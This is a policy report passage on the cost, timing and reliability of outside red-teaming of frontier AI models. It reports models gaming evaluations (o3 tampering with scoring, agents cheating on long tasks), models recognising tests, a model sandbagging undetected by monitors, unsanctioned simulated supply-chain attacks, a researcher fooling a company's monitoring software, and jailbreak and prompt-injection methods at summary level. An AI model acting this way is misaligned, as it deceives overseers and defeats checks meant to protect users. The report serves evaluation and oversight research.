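Testers often need a human baseline to compare with the model's score, which means paying people to attempt the same tasks. This gets more expensive as models improve. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that most of its original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, and that models could already do many of them, so METR was building longer ones. Bowley, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, assumes that a British security expert costs $125 to $190 an hour. At that rate, one attempt at an eight-hour task would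 cost $1,000 to $1,520, and one attempt at a 200-hour task would cost $25,000 to $38,000. Testers would want several attempts, since a single person may have a bad day.

Testers need infrastructure to run realistic tests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved from public hacking puzzles to its own simulated networks because the puzzles were too simple and rarely included the monitoring a real attacker would face. Since the incidents in July 2026, testers must also pay for better isolation and for someone to watch the agents.

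A human uplift trial in biology would need volunteers, laboratory space and a harmless substitute for the pathogen. IFP expects CAISI to develop many of its chemical and biological tests with agencies that have the right specialists, such as the Department of Energy. The centre has also worked with a private company, Scale AI, on a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

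Outside testing also requires lawyers. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published cover who may use the tester's work, what counts as confidential and how long it stays secret. A small evaluator that works with several developers has to agree to terms like these with each one before it can start.

### What automation makes cheaper

The Star describes four experts at the UK institute who asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used a custom program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The institute's red team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Custom software lets a team this small try far more attacks than it could by hand.

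Running standard tests has also become cheaper because new evaluators can use existing tools instead of building their own. The UK institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and METR has released Hawk, its system for running very large numbers of evaluations in the cloud.

People still have to work out what the results mean. IFP notes that evaluators must read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem, guessed by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful attempts at long tasks. Other models can help search the transcripts, but testers need to check those models' judgements too.

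Some of the most useful testing is still slow work done by individuals. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The researcher's notes would have revealed the plan almost immediately if the software had monitored them too. The weaknesses depended on how Anthropic's own systems fitted together, so no standard set of prompts would have found them.

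### How many testers would it take?

A rough estimate starts with five developers that each release six models a year. If four people spend 20 working days on each of four risk areas for every release, the total is:

5 × 6 × 4 × 20 × 4 = 9,600 person-days

At 220 working days a year, that is about 44 full-time testers. The starting figures are guesses, but published examples can replace each of them:

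| Input | Starting figure | Published example | Full-time testers if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 9, the number graded in the *AI Safety Index* | 79 |
| Releases per developer | 6 a year | 8, if METR's pace with OpenAI and Anthropic models in autumn 2025 continued | 58 |
| Risk areas | 4 | 18, the areas Microsoft tested for GPT-5 | 196 |
| Working days | 20 | 10, the length of the prompt-injection tests for GPT-5 | 22 |
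| People per risk area | 4 | 6, the size of METR's team at Anthropic | 65 |

Doubling any input doubles the estimate, so the number of risk areas matters most because it has the widest plausible range. Four is about right for the severe dangers OpenAI names when it describes independent evaluations: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself, and scheming. Some of Microsoft's 18 areas were probably narrow enough to need less than 80 person-days, so 196 may be too high, but a programme that covered everyday harms would clearly need far more people than one that didn't.

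Using all five published examples together gives an estimate of about 353 testers. The examples come from very different exercises, so this figure is more useful for showing how uncertain the estimate is than for deciding how many testers to hire.

GPT-5 allows a rough check of the starting estimate of 320 person-days for one release. OpenAI's 5,000 hours of outside work come to about 625 eight-hour days, nearly twice that estimate. But more than 400 people shared those hours, and their average of about 12 hours each is enough to try many ideas but hardly enough for one person to build a new test or follow up a strange result.

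The UK institute has enough staff to supply all 44 testers, but they also do research on alignment, control and other subjects. The estimate of 44 also leaves out the time needed to design tests. IFP's budget for CAISI allows $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations. If test design took up staff time in the same proportion, the work would need about 122 people. They wouldn't be interchangeable, because a virologist can't take over a hacking test when two companies release models in the same week.

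At IFP's rates, 44 testers would cost about $15 million a year, or roughly $22 million with support staff, contractors and computing. That is more than CAISI's budget. The estimate may still be too low, because IFP sets aside only 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing. Spread over 30 releases, the computing money comes to about $50,000 each. That would pay for the 50-billion-token test above only if a million tokens cost no more than a dollar, and at a dollar it would leave nothing for the other three risk areas.

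### Who is missing

Most of the money for outside testing goes to severe risks. The Star lists the UK institute's subjects as cyber threats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. IFP's cheaper plan for CAISI, at $26 million a year, would concentrate on weapons, cyber vulnerabilities, and propaganda and backdoors in Chinese models. METR studies whether people could lose control of AI. These priorities are sensible for organisations with few staff, but little of this money is meant for specialists in subjects such as eating disorders or housing discrimination. OpenAI consults doctors and an advisory council on well-being, but these advisers don't replace outside testers.

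Academics have some sources of support. The UK institute's Challenge Fund offered grants of up to £200,000 each from a total of £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That would cover 25 grants of the maximum size. A university group without a grant or free credits can still test a chatbot by hand, but it often won't be able to afford the tokens needed to test agents.

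GPT-4's testers mostly had ties to English-speaking countries, and covering more languages takes more people. Machine translation lets testers reuse their English prompts with little extra work, but it doesn't show which insults, scams or euphemisms people use in Hausa or Tamil, or whether the reply would cause harm where those languages are spoken. The estimate above doesn't account for language. Testing one of the four risk areas separately in ten more languages, with the same effort for each, would add 110 full-time testers.

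### Pay and disturbing material

Outside testers' pay varies widely. The GPT-4 testers whom the Financial Times interviewed typically earned $100 an hour, while participants in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge averaged about $15. At $100 an hour, OpenAI's 5,000 hours of testing for GPT-5 would have cost about $500,000, less than the value of the credits that one attacker used up through METR in three weeks.

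Little public evidence shows what contract testers earn now, and secrecy may be one reason. The excerpts OpenAI has published from contracts for pre-release assessments treat the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an assessor bound by them couldn't freely disclose its fee. Individual red-teamers may sign different contracts.

Even less is known about how the work affects testers. Someone who checks whether a model will produce child abuse stories or instructions for suicide has to read the replies, including those the safeguards should have blocked. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this can harm testers. Automation may reduce how much people have to read, but if software handles the easy cases, those left for human judgement may be the worst. Short contracts make the harm harder to manage, because distress may appear after the job has ended. Companies could publish how long testers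 spend on such material and what support they receive without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### The case for company money

OpenAI argues that outside assessment needs stable funding, and it offers assessors payment or free use of its models. There is a reasonable case for company funding, because AI companies create the need for testing and can afford it, and governments have so far paid for only part of it. If nobody paid testers, the work would fall to people with other incomes or wealthy employers, which would narrow the range of testers further.

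METR shows that a respected evaluator can operate without cash from AI companies. But it does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", and Gyges objects that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment. The tokens probably cost the developer less to provide than METR would pay for them, and without them METR would need much larger donations to run the same tests. They also create a conflict of interest, because the company can stop supplying them.

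Other funders can give testers some independence from developers. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for computing from the foundation Coefficient Giving in July 2026, and the research group can choose how to spend it. But even governments accept help from developers. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the AI Security Institute, will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

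The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Such a body could collect money from developers without letting them choose their own evaluators. It would still need enough money to buy tokens at developers' prices, or an agreement that developers would supply tokens to any evaluator it approved.

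## Whether testing keeps pace with new releases

Evaluators also need time with each model, and the developer decides how much they get before release. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut this time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's sources were eight OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testers had found some worrying abilities in GPT-4 only after two months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but were now sometimes given less than a week.

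When a journalist asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

Later that month, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. METR, which had tested both, said it did so "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software for letting the models act as agents. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR expected more effort to produce higher scores. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes a task in which o3 had to make a program run faster. METR still found that o3 tampered with the scoring instead in 5 of 24 experiments. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but its tests might not have revealed this.

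The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat exaggerates the change. GPT-4's outside testers each worked 10 to 40 hours over several months, so the six-month period involved at most a week of full-time work per person. But a longer period gives testers time to think about a strange result and come back to it.

### Documented testing windows

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Chen listed the testing periods that developers and evaluators have published. Chen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results. The table's figures for GPT-4o, o1-preview, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 come only from Chen's list, so they are less certain than the others. The last column gives the approximate number of weekdays, because some sources count calendar days and others count working days.

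| Model and release | Outside tester | Published period | What it measures | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers recruited by OpenAI | Early March until launch, then on to late June | Access to successive versions | About 50 before launch |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | September 3 to 9 | Access | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
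| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | Testing | 10 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks before release, with three weeks of testing | Access and testing | 20 of access, 15 of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | From September 22, seven days before launch | Access | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from November 13 | Testing | 6, if these were calendar days |
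| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Testing | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | April 2 to 9 | Testing | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Access | 10 |

The EU code's standard is at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Chen quotes AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluators, as stating that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to assess "substantially novel systems". Only GPT-4o and GPT-5 reached 20 days, but GPT-4o's window covered many testers and several versions of the model. METR confirms that it received access to GPT-5 four weeks before the release, and it spent about three of those weeks testing.

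Since the Financial Times report, the published testing windows have become longer and then shorter again. METR had more time with GPT-5 than with o3. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. But the UK institute had only three working days with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR's access to Mythos 5.1 that year was half the Code's period. The table doesn't establish a trend for the whole industry, because the testers and their work differed and many companies commission tests without publishing how long they took.

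Companies' survey answers suggest that some testers had longer access. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator before release. Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. Neither company named its testers, so outsiders could not ask them to confirm the figures. OpenAI reported two to three weeks for GPT-5, which is less than the four weeks METR had, perhaps because METR's access was not continuous.

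A long period of access doesn't guarantee much testing. Anyone can download DeepSeek's and Qwen's open-weight models and study them for as long as they like, but METR spent only about one workday trying to draw out the abilities of each of several such models. A large team can also do a lot of testing in a few days. It would help if system cards gave the dates of access, the number of people and the hours they worked, since none of these can substitute for the others.

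### Three working days with Opus 4.6

The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the 20 working days in the EU code. In Anthropic's system card, the institute says it used the time to examine one question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it internally. It found no sabotage. It also found that Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5.

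The institute could find a difference this large in three days, presumably because it already had suitable tasks and could compare the new model with older ones. But it tried only a limited number of scenarios and tested no other route to harm. It tested an early snapshot of the model, though it later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final version.

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of the model on Saturday, January 24, and a second on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Chen notes that Apollo says it had less time for testing than these dates suggest. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and co-wrote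 a statement for the system card that its tests were not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Time was only part of the problem, because another week with the same tests would probably have given Apollo more conversations in which the model suspected a test. Apollo needed time to design a better test, and even 20 business days might not have been enough. Its refusal to give an assessment was still useful, because readers might otherwise have taken the absence of egregious behaviour as a good result.

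### When the tests fall behind

A test can also become obsolete because models have outgrown it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a task would take a human if the model completes such tasks half the time. For o3, METR estimated about an hour and a half. Fourteen months later, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer set of software tasks and got three very different answers:

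| Treatment of attempts in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. OpenAI had provided the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards and the raw chain of thought, so a lack of access does not fully explain METR's difficulty. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but had to base this on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

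METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied even more on the developer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, METR mainly used information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran only a few tests of its own in ten business days. This approach was reasonable given the short time, and METR did find weaknesses in the model's open-ended research. But an evaluator that depends on a company's figures may repeat any errors in them.

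Developers have the same difficulty with their own tests. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, argues that capabilities are advancing much faster than Anthropic can maintain its formal testing procedures.

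### How often two developers release models

Between September 29, 2025, and September 28, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI introduced at least these language models:

| Developer | Models | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 with Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 | 10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6 Luna | 9 |

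These are minimum counts. They treat models released as a pair as one release and include Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. Leaving out specialised models would lower the counts but could miss important ones. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first to reach OpenAI's "high" level of cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

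If one team tested these 19 releases one after another, spending 20 business days on each, it would need 380 business days, and a year has about 250. The team would have to test several models at once, skip some or work faster. Both developers released models more often than the six times a year assumed in the staffing estimate above.

The number of releases is a poor measure of how much each model changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes the model as an upgrade on Opus 4.7 that remained weaker than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was a much larger step, so external testers would reasonably want more time with it.

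### What changes after launch

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said the model would go first to a limited set of organisations and reach other customers over the following days. On September 22, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card. On September 29, it added a new kind of product, always-on agents called "dots" that run on Astra. An outsider who began a 20-business-day test of Astra at launch would have been on day 18 that day.

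If an outsider has just tested for prompt injection in the email assistant from the beginning of this report, several ordinary changes could make her results out of date.

If the company updates the model, the tester will have to repeat her successful attacks and look for new ones that the old model might have resisted, because newer models aren't always safer in every respect. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 less robust than Opus 4.7 in several tests of agents, including some for prompt injection, although the product's safeguards closed the gap in practice.

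Or the company may give the assistant a tool for making payments. A hidden instruction that at worst could have made the assistant forward an email might now make it spend the customer's money.

Longer memory could also let an attacker plant an instruction in one message that the assistant acts on weeks later, when the customer asks about something else. The tester could not have found this weakness if she started every trial with a fresh conversation.

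Filters change too, sometimes because a company wants to block less. Fable 5's filters blocked requests to find vulnerabilities in source code, but Fable 5.1's filters allow them for all customers. A June test of what Fable 5 refused would therefore be misleading about Fable 5.1. Companies can also change a product by editing its instructions. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that updates to the system prompt on claude.ai had largely dealt with safety issues it had found in Mythos 5.

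Even a modest product has too many combinations to test them all. With two model versions, two filter settings, memory on or off and five tools that customers can each enable or disable, there are

2 × 2 × 2 × 2⁵ = 256

possible configurations. Testers have to decide which differences matter. OpenAI made such a choice with GPT-5's "pro" setting, which uses more computing power to answer a question. It did not repeat its safety tests in that setting because it considered the results for the ordinary reasoning version strong proxies. That may be reasonable for hate speech, but it is riskier for hacking, where the UK institute found that larger token budgets let models complete harder tasks.

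### How testers could keep up

Lighter tests for small updates would leave more time for the models that most need testing. The access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose work this way. Similarly, Anthropic publishes a system card for each major release, but its policy requires a fresh public analysis of severe risks only when a model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

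It is hard to decide which releases count as small. Opus 4.8 did not exceed Mythos Preview's abilities, but it was more vulnerable to some attacks than the model it replaced. Adding a payment tool might not raise a benchmark score. A sensible rule would therefore consider new tools, memory and weaker filters as well as capability, and even the lightest test would repeat known jailbreaks and prompt injections on the finished product.

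Automation makes those tests easier to repeat and can fit a wider search into a short window. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic launched twenty AI agents in parallel to look for bad behaviour, pooled their findings, asked a model for twenty new lines of investigation and launched twenty more agents. The agents found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused ordinary requests for help making controlled drugs but occasionally complied when the same request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question. A small human team might have taken much longer to find this.

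But people still have to check the automated tests. The LessWrong commentary complains that most of Opus 4.6's system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Ordinary mistakes also get through. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a medical benchmark 19 days after launch because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. Automated tests are probably least reassuring when they find nothing, and most useful for finding failures that a person can then confirm.

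Continuous testing would not be tied to launch dates. METR's first Frontier Risk Report examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and how the companies used and monitored them. In its *Progress Report* for March to June 2026, METR argues that repeating this kind of assessment periodically is much more promising for misalignment risks than examining each model at its public release. This seems right for risks that begin inside the company, since employees may use a model for months before customers do.

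A company-wide review every few months would not catch a filter that changed last week. To test deployed products, outsiders would need lasting access to the version customers use, a fixed set of tests to run regularly, and notice of changes to the model, tools, memory and filters. Without that notice, testers would find it hard to interpret a sudden change in results. Companies would have to keep some details of filters confidential, but they could disclose that a filter had changed without explaining how to get around it.

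Evaluators who get earlier access risk studying a version that the company then changes, as happened with GPT-5.5. After the UK institute found its six-hour universal jailbreak, OpenAI said it had addressed the issue, and the company's own external red-teaming campaigns found that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the institute could not properly test that configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked.

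Companies could split the testing period so that evaluators do the slow work on an early checkpoint, then repeat their most important attacks on the finished product. If a company changed its safeguards during the last few days, it would delay the release until the evaluators had tested it again.

Delaying a release makes customers wait for a useful product and may let a competitor release first. It also doesn't improve outside testing if evaluators can't use the extra time. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because of its large increase in capabilities, but both the length of that delay and the model's capabilities were unusual. GPT-5.5 needed a much shorter delay, perhaps a few more days, so that the team that had broken its safeguards could attack the repaired version.

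## What red-team results prove and whether flaws get fixed

If the UK institute had broken GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards, OpenAI would have known that the repair had failed. The public would have learned much less from an unsuccessful attempt, because testers can miss a hard-to-find flaw even after several days of trying.

One successful attack proves that a flaw exists if others can reproduce it and someone competent has checked that the output is harmful. The proof covers only the version of the product tested, on the date of the test. It doesn't show how often customers will encounter the flaw or how much damage it could do.

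### The arithmetic of repeated attacks

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and that no attempt affects another. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 0.1%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Other values give:

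| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A company can truthfully report that its model resists 99.9% of attacks, even though an attacker using a script to make repeated attempts would probably get through in an afternoon.

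Testers who never succeed can work out how high *p* could be before their result became surprising. By convention, they look for the value at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If testers make *n* attempts without a success, the upper limit on the true success rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n* for large *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 failed attempts, the limit is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the testers can't rule out a rate just under 1%, at which an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed more often than not. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts without a success. The testers also need a reliable judge of which attempts succeeded, because the limit doubles if the judge misses half of the real successes.

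Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which they rarely are in practice. If testers send the same trick in 300 wordings and the model has learned to resist that trick, most will fail for the same reason. The testers will have learned little more than they would have from a handful of attempts, and almost nothing about other tricks.

Attackers also adapt, because each refusal gives them a clue about what to try next. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success, and what he learns from each attempt raises that chance by a tenth of its current value. He then has about a 70% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts, compared with 5% if he learned nothing. This invented example shows why a limit based on a fixed list of prompts may not hold against someone who adapts. Once he finds an attack that works, he can reuse it or post it online.

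None of this measures how often ordinary customers see harmful replies, since most of them aren't attacking the system. OpenAI estimated that rate separately in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and used software to label the results. It predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, whose real rates it could measure, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. Outside testers don't normally have customers' conversations, so they can't make this kind of estimate.

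### What large competitions found

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK institute held a month-long public competition to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition's design and results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked 22 models from eight companies in 44 simulated workplaces, where each agent had tools and had to follow rules, such as not revealing another patient's medical records. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Software judged the attempts, and government experts decided appeals.

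Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models. The results look very different depending on what one counts:

| What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts as a share of all attempts | About 3.4% |
| Successes as a share of sessions, each of which could include several attempts | 12.7% |
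| Forbidden behaviours that one selected attack produced | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
| Forbidden behaviours that at least one of ten selected attacks produced | Nearly all, for most models |

The 3.4% success rate per attempt includes beginners' first tries, while the selected attacks show what someone could do starting with a good collection of attacks. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would be about 29%, far lower than with ten selected attacks. Many of the selected attacks had already beaten the models in the test, which helps explain their high success rates. But they also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

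Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks that participants typed directly. Testing only typed attacks would have missed the more serious weakness.

An analysis of the competition's data also found that differences in models' general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in their robustness. This gives little support to the idea that more capable models are naturally safer.

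In Anthropic's February 2025 challenge, only four of the 339 participants passed every level. If Anthropic had hired 20 of those participants at random, it would have had about a 78% chance of picking none of the four, and might have concluded that nobody could do it. Public competitions are useful partly because they reach unusually skilled attackers a company wouldn't know to invite.

The bounty company HackerOne and the training platform Hack The Box ran a smaller contest in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. The drop suggests that layered defences stop many people who can beat a single one, though some players may have run out of time.

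### How long experts need to find a universal jailbreak

The UK institute often measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that the institute had found one in every system it had tested. The information these attacks produced was nearly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. The time needed varied enormously:

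| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, tested for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| The same model, tested for other harms and for biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies, tested for biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies uses these differences to explain why reports about jailbreaks conflict. A company may put great effort into protecting its model against requests about biological weapons and publish an impressive system card, and then somebody online may quickly get the same model to write something offensive. Davies attributes the improvement to this targeted investment and expects attackers to keep finding more sophisticated methods.

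Time is a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. The 10-minute attack was already public, so the team only had to find it and apply it, while the 7-hour attack was new. UK AISI's experts also get better with practice and sometimes have inside information that a criminal wouldn't. The institute expects a novice to take far longer, though the novice may only need to wait for someone else to publish the attack.

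More recent results concern cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak the institute found for GPT-5.5 in six hours worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with many steps. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute then found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch in July 2026, some within hours. The earlier 7-hour result came from a biology test, so these times don't show that safeguards have weakened since then.

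Hours of expert work may also become a less reliable measure of how much effort an attack takes. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

Companies decide how many attempts to allow in a red-team test, who judges them and which safeguards to leave on. A model that resists 95% of attacks in one company's test may therefore be easier to break than one that resists 80% in another's.

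Even scores from the same company can be hard to compare. OpenAI warns that figures in its older system cards generally don't match those in its newest ones, because it keeps changing its policies, test questions and automated judges. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% in one of OpenAI's tests for known prompt injections and 91.0% in another. Neither score is comparable with the model's result in Gray Swan's test, which allowed 15 attempts per scenario.

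The choice of attacks can favour a newer model. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI says it expected older models to do worse on its fixed jailbreak tests in general, because attacker models had written the prompts to defeat those older models. The gap might have been narrower if an attacker had spent as long studying Astra as the older models. In a November 2026 case study, the AI Security Institute likewise found that the choice of attacks can make tests of monitoring software misleading.

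Results also depend on the judge. The organisers of the agent competition used a stricter automated judge to select attacks for their benchmark than they had used during the contest, so some of the 62,000 successes presumably wouldn't have passed it. In tests where one failure in many attempts counts as failing, a single mistake by the judge can change the result. OpenAI therefore expects such scores to vary more as the number of attempts rises, and described its GPT-5.6 results as directional.

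Two reasonable tests ranked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than Sol. The institute ran both models through simulated cybersecurity exercises, with Astra's cyber filters switched off to see what it would attempt. Astra may well behave better than Sol in everyday programming and worse in hacking exercises, but neither test measures how often the finished product would attack someone.

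A fair comparison would give every model the same attacks, number of attempts and judge, and would state which safeguards were on. The agent competition came close, but its organisers added o3 after participants had already practised for weeks. They warn that this may have inflated o3's failure rate.

### Models that recognise tests or cheat

The rule of three is useful only if a model behaves in tests as it does with customers. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception might look harmless in a test it recognised and behave differently after release. More attempts wouldn't solve this. If a model recognises all 300 attempts as tests, the upper limit on its failure rate applies only to tests it can recognise.

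There is little evidence so far that models deliberately do badly in tests without being told to. In 2025, UK AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no case of a model reasoning openly about underperforming, although a few models noticed the test and acted differently. The search relied largely on the models' written reasoning. OpenAI has since found that Astra, when researchers instruct it to underperform, can do so without its monitors detecting it, so a similar search of Astra's transcripts would be less reassuring. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

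Some red-team results depend more than others on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. If a model gives correct instructions for a weapon, they are dangerous whether or not it thought the request was a test. But the result of testing whether an agent would sabotage its employer depends heavily on whether the agent believes the employer is real. In its first Frontier Risk Report, METR put little weight on benchmarks for this kind of misbehaviour and more on incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions.

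When a model cheats, testers can see exactly what it did and still not know how to score it. This is why METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed so widely. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Running more tasks would make each estimate more precise, but METR would still have to decide which one to use.

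### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues asked in 2024 whether red-teaming was "security theater", a measure that makes people feel safer without protecting them. They accepted that it could be valuable and that companies might use it well in private, but they objected to presenting it as a remedy for every risk of generative AI.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a newer objection, summed up in its title. It appeared after leading companies had committed to letting outside evaluators examine their operations, and it discusses how to make the results useful. With GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR had extensive access but still couldn't produce a measurement it trusted. Deeper access can help, but a company shouldn't get credit for safety just because it let evaluators in.

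*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a similar argument about the danger of people losing control of AI. Cotra, who works with METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague for outsiders to confirm or refute. It is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the published tests. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can check their judgement. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

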